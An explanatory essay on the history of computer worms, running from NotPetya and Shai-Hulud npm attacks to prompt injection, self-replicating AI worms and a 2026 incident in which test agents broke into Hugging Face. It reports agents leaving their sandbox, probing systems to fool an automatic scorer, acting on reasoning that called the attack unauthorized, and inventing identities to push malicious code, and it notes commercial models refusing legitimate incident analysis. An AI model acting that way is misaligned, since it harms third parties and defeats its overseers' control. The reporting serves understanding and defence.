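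Like WannaCry, NotPetya demanded payment, but nobody could recover the files. A Ukrainian official said that it had disabled about a tenth of the country's computers, half of them beyond repair. The usual figure of 500,000 infections in Ukraine, which implies about 670,000 worldwide, comes from one anonymous expert who had worked on the clean-up at several large companies. No response stopped NotPetya as the web address had stopped WannaCry, but its spread was limited because it moved within networks and did not search the internet for new ones. It still reached international companies such as the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

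### How reliable the damage estimates are

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Their estimates are rough, but they show their calculations.

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti relied mainly on an academic study that added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight large companies. The study also compared those companies' business customers with similar firms that had not dealt with a victim, and attributed another $7.3 billion to the disruption. The total of $9.1 billion leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, but it includes lost sales that competitors may have picked up. Halstead and Righetti also tried scaling up a figure from Ukraine's finance minister, which gave only $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber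 police had dismissed such numbers as "rather arbitrary calculations". The real cost could easily be a few times higher or lower than $10 billion.

The WannaCry estimate is weaker. Halstead and Righetti started from a published estimate that the worm cost English hospitals about £6 million, and extrapolated to the rest of the health service and then to the world. They say they have little confidence in the result. They also calculated an upper limit of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000. Other extrapolations from the hospital figure, and from a government estimate of £92 million for the health service, range from $4.4 billion to $68 billion. WannaCry therefore probably cost in the low billions, and $1 billion is the cautious end of the range.

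Figures for older worms are much less reliable. One widely used collection lists a cost of $65 billion for SoBig, a 2003 email worm that mostly sent spam. That would make it several times as costly as NotPetya. At a single congressional hearing that year, estimates of SoBig's cost from witnesses and documents ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Melissa caused more than $1 billion in damage according to some accounts, but its author admitted to a little over $80 million in his plea agreement.

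Many of the largest figures came from one security company, mi2g, whose data imply that annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of several hundred organisations over the same period found 1.6-fold growth. If the 1999 figure was right and damage grew at the survey's rate, the total for 2003 was about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. The collection's compiler also chose the highest figure wherever sources disagreed, because he wanted to show that cyberattacks cost less than people feared even on pessimistic assumptions. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the figures from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

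### Shai-Hulud and its successors, 2025 to 2026

Programmers rarely write all of their software themselves. Their machines automatically fetch components, called packages, from a public store called a package registry. npm is the largest registry for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported more than 500 compromised packages.

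Shai-Hulud searched developers' machines for credentials, especially for cloud services and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the worm then logged in to npm as the developer and added itself to more packages. It also posted the stolen credentials publicly. GitHub, which owns npm, removed the compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

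A new version appeared two months later. NCSC's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) reported almost 500 compromised packages on 25 November. WASOC's *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), a Western Australian government notice, called this version destructive and warned that it ran during package installation. The packages belonged to well-known software companies, including Zapier, PostHog and Postman, according to the security site BeyondMachines.

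The attacks continued in August 2026, when a variant called ChainDrop spread after someone took over a single GitHub account (Underhill, *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). Muncaster (2026) reported over 400 affected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported more than 1,300 on the same day. Neither number shows how many machines ran the worm. Two billion installs a month is about 2.8 million an hour, so even a short outbreak could reach a great many machines. But many projects stay on an older version of a package, and one automated system may install the same package thousands of times.

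*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September researchers found four new package releases containing a version of Shai-Hulud they had already documented, 111 days after its last appearance. According to the headline, it had slipped past npm's malware scanning. By October, the commentator Trent (2026) was describing such worms as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

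On 8 October another variant compromised the npm package tensorlake. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reported that the worm looked for cloud credentials and the settings files of Anthropic's Claude. The worm also deleted the user's files if somebody cancelled the stolen GitHub credentials. Responders usually cancel credentials before cleaning up, which would have triggered the deletion. npm withdrew the release.

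### The trusted host of 2025

Shai-Hulud exploited developers' credentials and automatic installation much as the Morris worm had exploited trusted hosts. In 1988, a machine would accept a user's identity from a trusted neighbouring machine. npm accepts a new release from anyone with the right credential, and developers' machines accept the release because it comes from npm. Installing a package can also run a script included in it, usually before anyone has checked what the script does. If the machine belongs to another developer, it may hold credentials for other packages, which the worm can use to spread further.

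IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) summarises the experience of Sygnia, a company that helps organisations recover from attacks. Ordinary intruders move from machine to machine, but Shai-Hulud spreads by using stolen credentials. One machine that builds software may have access to a company's code, its cloud services and the systems its customers use. Sygnia also found companies that used their own compromised packages internally, so a machine they had just rebuilt could fetch the worm again. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center also had machines reinfected in 1988.

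Unlike a trusted host, which asked for no password, npm checks a credential, and the credential is genuine. But the check shows only that someone has the credential, not that this person is the developer. The scale is also different. An administrator in 1988 trusted particular machines, usually nearby, and could in principle list them all. Someone who installs one package today may receive hundreds of others that it depends on, written by people she has never heard of.

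### Whether trust really moved

These cases suggest that as personal computers became safer, worms began spreading through places where people checked less. Part of this is true by definition, because a worm can spread only if machines accept something they should have rejected. Any successful worm will therefore seem to confirm the pattern. Only the claim that the weak places changed could be wrong.

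Conficker and WannaCry each attacked ordinary Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, just as Code Red, Slammer and Blaster had. This is evidence that the weakness worms exploited had not changed, although better defaults had made it less common.

Mirai fits the pattern better. Factory passwords were an old weakness, but manufacturers had repeated it in millions of units of a new kind of machine. Mirai's infections were also concentrated in different countries. The United States had 43.9 percent of Code Red's infections and 34.5 percent of Conficker's, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5 percent of Mirai's.

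NotPetya and Shai-Hulud used trust that had grown partly out of efforts to make software easier to maintain. Automatic updates addressed slow patching, but they work only if computers accept what the supplier sends. The tensorlake worm produced valid provenance records, which are signed statements of where a package was built. Developers had introduced these records to help users recognise genuine releases.

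The list of 17 worms could still be misleading, because it includes only those for which someone publicly claimed more than $800 million in damage, and such claims are unreliable. It also omits Blaster and Mirai. Adding both would give 14 worms in the six years to 2004 and five in the next 19, so the yearly rate would still have fallen by almost nine tenths.

Other evidence does not depend on which worms are listed. The highest advertised price for a powerful attack on widely used software rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million, though this may partly reflect greater demand. Attackers now usually need to combine three or four flaws to get the control over a computer that the NSA's attack gained with one, which is good evidence that breaking directly into a personal computer became harder.

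Attackers' motives may also explain some of the decline in worms on personal computers. WannaCry's creators received at most about $250,000, while North Korea stole $81 million in one targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank. Criminals who want money have reason to avoid a worm that attracts worldwide attention, as Conficker's creators discovered. The decline therefore does not prove that personal computers were safe from worms.

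Unpatched computers remained a weakness throughout, and cheap devices and automatic software delivery added new ones. Mirai, NotPetya and Shai-Hulud each got into many machines in a way that better patching would not have fixed, using a password, an update or a credential that the system was designed to accept.

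## AI agents as automated users, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent usually works with the passwords and permissions of the person who runs it, so other systems treat its actions as that person's own. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a cheaper phone contract and cancel the old one. The software around the language model sends it the request and a list of tools it may use, such as a browser or a mail program. The model outputs an action, such as opening a web page. The software performs the action and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model outputs another action. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or somebody stops it.

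A classic worm repeats fixed steps. The Morris worm had four ways into a machine, and closing all four made a machine safe from it. Once the analysts at MIT and Berkeley had reconstructed the program, they knew what every copy would do. An agent can read an error message and try something else, or look up the manual for an unfamiliar system. An analyst who took its software apart would learn much less about what it would do, because its next step depends on the model and on whatever the agent has just read.

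The intruder Clifford Stoll watched changed his approach from one machine to the next, as human intruders always have, but he had to do all the work himself. An agent combines some of that flexibility with a worm's ability to run unattended in many copies. However, an agent is far slower than a worm like Slammer because the model has to generate text before each action.

Like the worms at Xerox PARC, most AI agents are on a machine because somebody wants them there. The problem is that people other than the user can also give them instructions.

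### Instructions and data

In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the employer's system to approve the application. A recruiter who noticed the sentence would know that it came from the applicant, who has no authority over the decision. A language model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one run of text and cannot reliably tell which sentences carry authority.

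Programs have treated data as instructions before, as when the Morris worm sent an overlong request to the finger service. Many websites later had a flaw called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a form became part of a command to the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent the first flaw by checking the length of a request, and the second by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the text never acts as a command.

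Language models offer no such separation between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Developers can try to detect suspicious text, mark which parts of the input are data, or train the model to give real instructions priority. The NCSC regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two".

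It prefers to describe an agent as a "confusable deputy", meaning a program with authority that an outsider can trick into using it on his behalf, much like a clerk who pays out money on a forged letter. This description draws attention to how much authority the agent has, which limits what a forged instruction can achieve.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* quotes OpenAI as saying that the nature of prompt injection "makes deterministic security guarantees challenging". This means a developer can make the attack fail more often but cannot promise that it will always fail. OpenAI advises people to keep an agent logged out of websites when its task does not require an account.

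An attack that usually fails can still succeed if it is repeated enough times. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration. By contrast, once Keith Bostic's patch closed the hole in sendmail, every attempt through that hole failed, however many times it was repeated.

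### Morris II

Early in 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed that injected text could also copy itself, in an experiment they named Morris II. *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier, 2024) reproduces their summary. The researchers tested email assistants that used Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4 or the free model LLaVA. An incoming message contained text that led the model to repeat that text in its output. When the assistant sent the output to somebody else, the recipient's assistant received the text too. In one version the assistants leaked personal data from stored mail, and in another they sent spam. The researchers tried written text and images, with and without knowledge of the model's inner workings.

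SoS-VO's *Here Come the AI Worms* reports that the researchers did all this in test environments, never against an assistant that the public used. Nobody had yet seen such a worm outside a laboratory.

Morris II fits Spafford's definition of a worm only loosely, because it was text and did nothing until an assistant read it. The version that stole data also had to wait for a user's question to bring up the infected message. Morris II therefore resembles the Christmas Tree program of 1987, except that an assistant took the place of the person who opened the mail. Many people learned to be wary of odd messages from friends after Melissa and ILOVEYOU, but an assistant whose job is to read the whole inbox cannot avoid reading such messages.

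According to MediaPost, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi predicted that such worms would appear in real products "in the next few years". Nearly three years later that does not seem to have happened, though other researchers have built on the idea. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a review of prompt injection attacks, lists three AI worms, including a demonstration involving AI coding assistants. Newer models have replaced the ones in the 2024 tests, so those tests are poor evidence of how often a current assistant would obey such a message. If OpenAI and the British centre are right that nobody can fully remove the underlying weakness, it is still there.

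### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Morris II involved a handful of assistants that its authors controlled. In early 2026, a great many agents belonging to strangers began reading one another's messages on the open internet.

Many of them ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It ran an agent on the user's computer, took requests through messaging apps and could work with the user's mail, files and accounts. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay about such agents, points out that small text files of about 50 kilobytes define each one. An agent could therefore spread by copying those files to another computer and starting the copy there, without moving a language model. The essay treats this as a danger separate from security flaws and misuse.

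In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where agents posted and replied to one another while people watched. Agents were instructed on joining to return every few hours and follow the directions they found there. An agent that did so read text from thousands of strangers while holding its user's credentials. The user also had to trust that nobody would tamper with the directions.

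Within days the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and alter Moltbook's database. It contained about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to log in to the site, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Anyone who found the hole could have posted as any agent or rewritten existing posts, and so put instructions in front of every agent that read them. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of hearing from Wiz. Companies had often left databases open by mistake, but this one mattered more than most because agents might act on what it contained.

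The database also listed only about 17,000 owners for the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook did not check that an account belonged to an agent, so people could post as agents, and nobody could be sure how much of the conversation came from them. Moltbook was as open as the early ARPANET but lacked its small community of users who knew one another.

### The laboratory worms of 2026

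By June 2026 researchers had built a worm that used an agent to decide how to enter each machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, who describe it in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, ran it only in an isolated virtual network, with a small, freely available model. It reached half the network in about five days using only flaws that were already public.

Guan and colleagues withheld the program, the name of the model and parts of the design. They consulted Canadian authorities before publishing, and they are working with the University of Toronto on a way for qualified researchers to request access for defensive work. According to Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, they hope the prototype will help people prepare for such attacks. The MIT and Berkeley groups also withheld their reconstructed code in 1988. The precaution is sensible, but it makes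 it hard for outsiders to judge how much Guan and colleagues' result depended on the choice of model.

A month earlier, Palisade Research had found that AI models could copy themselves onto other machines without human help, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

On 12 October Anthropic concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and TV boxes. The developer of a large model can monitor it and shut it down in the data centre where it runs, but nobody has that control over a small model that anyone can download. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company as saying there would be "no centralized point to shut off".

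*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes part of the evidence, a test on a simulated network of eight cloud computers. Anthropic made the computers behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. The worm had to spread to the others and set up a working model on each. Of the freely available models Anthropic tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole task, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. Anthropic estimated from small models' rate of improvement that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

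Anthropic expected such a worm to spread slowly, with infections doubling every few days. If they doubled every three days, it would take about 17 doublings, or seven weeks, to go from one device to 100,000, whereas Mirai infected more than 50,000 in less than a day. Anthropic was more worried about removing the worm afterwards, and urged people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Conficker's long survival makes that worry believable.

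### What the tests left out

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that Anthropic's experiment "was engineered to succeed". He objected that Anthropic's test software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

The first two objections are good ones against anyone who expects models to start spreading on their own. They matter less to a warning about misuse, since Morris also wrote his worm to spread and launched it himself. The missing passwords are a more serious problem. Anthropic showed that an agent could install itself on an open device, but its test could not measure how many household devices are open or how often an agent would get into one that wasn't open. Mirai showed that a great many were nearly open in 2016, but some countries have since banned the shared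 factory passwords it relied on, so the number may be lower now.

Guan and colleagues also tested their worm against easy targets, on a network with no internal barriers. They call this a worst case and expect that even basic divisions would have substantially limited the worm's reach. They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, noted that not all experts saw a reason to panic. The quotation in that title is partly right, because fixing one weakness does not stop a worm that can look for several kinds. But this worm relied on publicly known weaknesses, many of which patches and better passwords would have removed.

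Size is another obstacle. Slammer fitted in a single network message. A model with 26 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 26 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. That is about half a million times the size of the files that define an OpenClaw agent. Copying that much data is easy to notice, and the receiving machine needs enough memory to run the model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who says these demands make it "not currently feasible" for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself.

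That view is reasonable for the largest models, but Anthropic's warning concerned small ones. In a separate experiment, the company ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's free model Gemma 4 on 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or about $825 in all. No single box had enough memory for the model, and together they ran it slowly. A model of this size therefore no longer needs a data centre, but a worm would still have to control a group of such boxes to run it. An agent whose model stays on a company's servers avoids this difficulty, but the company can cut it off.

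Guan and colleagues recommend that organisations use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does, but warn that finding a weakness helps only if somebody can act on it quickly. Slow spread also helps defenders by giving people time to notice a worm and respond, though Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

There appears to have been no public report by early December 2026 of an AI worm spreading outside a laboratory. AI agents had caused trouble on real systems, notably in the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But Shai-Hulud and its successors had shown that a worm needed only stolen credentials to compromise hundreds of packages. While that keeps working, attackers have little reason to switch to AI worms, which are slower and easier to notice.

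### AI as the author of an ordinary worm

Attackers could also use AI to write a worm that contains no AI. The expert in Live Science considered a similar danger, criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks, more realistic than models roaming the internet. Halstead and Righetti estimated how much AI might add to the risk of destructive worms like WannaCry and NotPetya.

They argue that the hardest part of making such a worm is developing what they call an "elite exploit". Such an exploit, like the one the NSA lost in 2017, needs no action by the user, gives extensive control over the machine and works on widely used software. In their scenario, they suppose that access to the best AI models would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop one in three months of full-time work. They also suppose that anyone can download these models and that the models have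 no safeguards.

Halstead and Righetti, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, about the scenario. Direct estimates suggested that the risk would be roughly three to five times what it would be with no further progress in AI. The median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage during 2026 about tripled, and median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. A separate calculation, which counted only the first major worm, gave an increase in expected damage of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

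The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each wave, so a few different participants could have moved the median noticeably. Respondents had also read an early version of the report before answering, which makes their broad agreement with its authors weaker evidence. They disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to launch such worms and how capable mid-level attackers were. Halstead and Righetti call the underlying evidence fragmentary and ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

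The estimates also depend on the scenario coming true. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large improvement at developing attacks, so Halstead and Righetti consider both dates conservative. They did not think the scenario had come true when they wrote, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

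The survey also asked about two precautions. A company could keep a model on its own servers with safeguards, or it could give vetted defenders unrestricted access four months before everyone else could download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that either precaution would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed about how much. Several doubted that four months would be enough. Slammer supports their doubt, since many administrators had still not installed the patch six months after its release.

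## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion compared with 1988

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. No person had directed them to do so. The test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could turn software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for it.

### What the two companies knew

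The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped it and announced it on 16 July. By then its staff knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model the agents used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's security alerts went off on 19 July. The company identified its own models as the intruder on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

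OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face, on 11 July, to find out that its models were responsible. Morris learned much sooner that his worm was out of control. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, he came back from dinner to find Cornell's computers sluggish, and briefly considered releasing a second worm to stop the first.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of its loss of control only after hearing from Hugging Face. OpenAI's own alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

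There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after its agents caused an outage. It made repairs and restarted the tests before the people in charge of the response understood what the agents had been doing.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline at the end of July; Fortune's reports give both the 27th and the 29th as the date. OpenAI added to its own statement on 28 and 29 July. On 26 August it released a 37-page report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested. OpenAI had named its models 15 days before its engineers gave new details at a conference on 5 August, so the Foundation for American Innovation is wrong to write that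 the truth emerged weeks later in a conference talk.

### How Hugging Face responded

An AI system that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The agents had reached no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

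Hugging Face then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack material. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the freely available Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the records within the company.

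In 1988 the sites that understood the worm quickly were those with the Unix source code. Hugging Face had a similar advantage, since it could run a large model without anyone's permission. A smaller company might have had to ask a provider for an exception during an attack. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work.

The account of the refusals comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on openly shared models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved the case for openness. But the company was careful not to argue against safeguards on commercial models. It advised that, before an incident, defenders choose and check a model they can run in-house, which is sensible whatever one thinks of open models.

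### How far the comparison goes

Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, called the intrusion the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm, according to Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026). He was comparing how the two events would change people's thinking about their infrastructure. The history after 1988 gives mixed support for this forecast. DARPA funded a response team within weeks of the worm, but Windows still had insecure defaults 15 years later.

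Schneier (2026) wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the Morris worm "was also an experiment that escaped the lab". This description fits OpenAI's models better than it fits the worm. Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers and misjudged how fast it would multiply, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its models contained. The runaway worm at Xerox PARC is a closer match in this respect, although it never left its own network.

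Neither Morris nor OpenAI seems to have intended any damage, but accounts of the agents' behaviour differ. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it asked only for a simulation. OpenAI later reported that some agents did take destructive actions, to stop the transfer of private data. Forlini wrote in July that the models did not know they were hacking, but the August findings contradict this for at least some of them. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning before it carried on.

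Hugging Face first believed that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce answers by cheating, and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade, so the intrusion did not help them.

Investigators could discover this because OpenAI had kept records. It gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The analysts of 1988 had only the worm's machine code and had to guess why Morris had included the one-in-seven rule. But they could get the code without Morris's help, because thousands of computers had copies. OpenAI's models stayed with OpenAI, and Hugging Face could not tell which company's model had attacked it. OpenAI also limited the outside review to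 the week of 7 to 13 July and did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

The two events also differed in how far they spread. The agents seriously damaged one outside company's security, and OpenAI found that they had used accounts on four other services along the way. They did not copy themselves from host to host, so they were not a worm. OpenAI's tests had started the roughly 700 agents involved, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. Nobody could shut down the Morris worm from one place once it was on other people's machines.

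The agents were more like the intruder Clifford Stoll watched in 1986 and 1987 than like the worm. They looked for particular information, collected credentials and tried something else when an attempt failed. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing. The actions averaged one every 22 seconds for about four and a half days, a pace no single person could have kept up at a keyboard. Security specialists in Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) recognised the techniques and thought ordinary precautions still applied, but said that an agent works faster than a person and persists after a person would have given up.

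Unlike copies of a worm, the agents also behaved differently from one another, even though they ran on the same model. Some refused to join in, and one agent's reasoning described the attack on Hugging Face as "clearly unethical". An investigator who understood one agent could not assume that the others would behave the same way.

### Accident or failure of containment

The Foundation for American Innovation calls the intrusion a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow used this term in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for failures in complex systems that even flawless management cannot prevent. The foundation argues that people should expect such incidents, and even welcome them while they do little damage, because the lessons will help against deliberate attacks. It also warns against banning kinds of experiments instead of preparing to respond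 when one escapes. It acknowledges that Perrow came to a different conclusion, that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies.

Critics see a more ordinary failure of containment and oversight. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* quotes the security specialist Jake Williams, who called it a control failure and said that a model able to do these things "was not fully contained in a sandbox" (a closed-off test environment). California's complaint goes further, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

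OpenAI concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred", and its findings support the critics. It had systems for monitoring the models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It calculated that the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. In a later experiment, adding the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's public products use could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The task also made matters worse. The test's 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed among themselves came from that group.

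The other reading also has some support. The agents used previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI could not simply have patched them beforehand. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers still did not know how to prevent one. This supports both readings, because it implies that the incident was foreseeable as well as hard to prevent.

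Similar incidents happened outside OpenAI. Days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. Two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that had left test machines connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs with models from both companies. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to try to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused.

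These cases suggest that more escapes are likely, but good management might still prevent them. Anthropic had left a connection open, and OpenAI had left its monitors off. OpenAI might not have been able to rule out the first escape, but it could have noticed what its agents were doing much sooner. The "normal accident" reading is therefore more useful as a reason to prepare for the next incident than as an explanation of this one.

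### Who answers for it

Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law under which Morris was convicted. One obstacle is the ruling in Morris's case, which required prosecutors to prove that he intended to gain unauthorised access, though not that he intended harm. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

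Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggest a way around this. The act now also covers people who recklessly cause damage, and a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to test a capable model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside. But that provision applies recklessness only to the damage, and the person must still have accessed the computer intentionally. They also cite a case in which a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage, but Porsche, like Morris, had meant to reach the machines. They note that no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

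Prosecutors appear to have filed no criminal charges by early December, although an executive order in June had directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. The act also lets victims sue, but Hugging Face has publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation.

State officials have been more active. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware, which had approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Fifteen states, including Alabama, told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing and stop the tests until it could show they were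 safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In the U.S. Senate, Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Two lawsuits seek to hold OpenAI directly responsible for what its agents do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued in San Francisco on 29 September, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

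California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance. This case concerns what the company did before and after the intrusion, so it does not depend on whether anyone intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

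The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published its findings and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI developer had identified. The last point is a fair objection to treating OpenAI as uniquely careless, but it does not explain why the company's monitors were off.

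California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state objects to making the public pay for protection against AI companies' experiments. After the Morris worm, customers bore most of the losses from flaws that vendors had left unfixed. If California wins, OpenAI would bear more of the cost of its experiment.

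## Emergency response teams, from CERT to AI incidents

On 8 November 1988, six days after the Morris worm appeared, more than 75 researchers and administrators met at the National Computer Security Center in Maryland to review what had happened. According to the center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), an "old boy network" of computer scientists, rather than government staff, had analysed and removed the worm. The participants unanimously made 11 recommendations, several of which would have brought the same kind of help to people without contacts in that network.

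They wanted a national centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour, and a team of specialists it could assemble quickly. If the network failed, a bank of telephone lines would play recorded news and instructions. Administrators needed a way to check who had written a patch and whether it was safe, and people who supplied patches in good faith needed protection from lawsuits. Operators also needed training, because many had not recognised the worm on their own machines, and in 1986 some had refused to believe that Clifford Stoll's intruder was in theirs.

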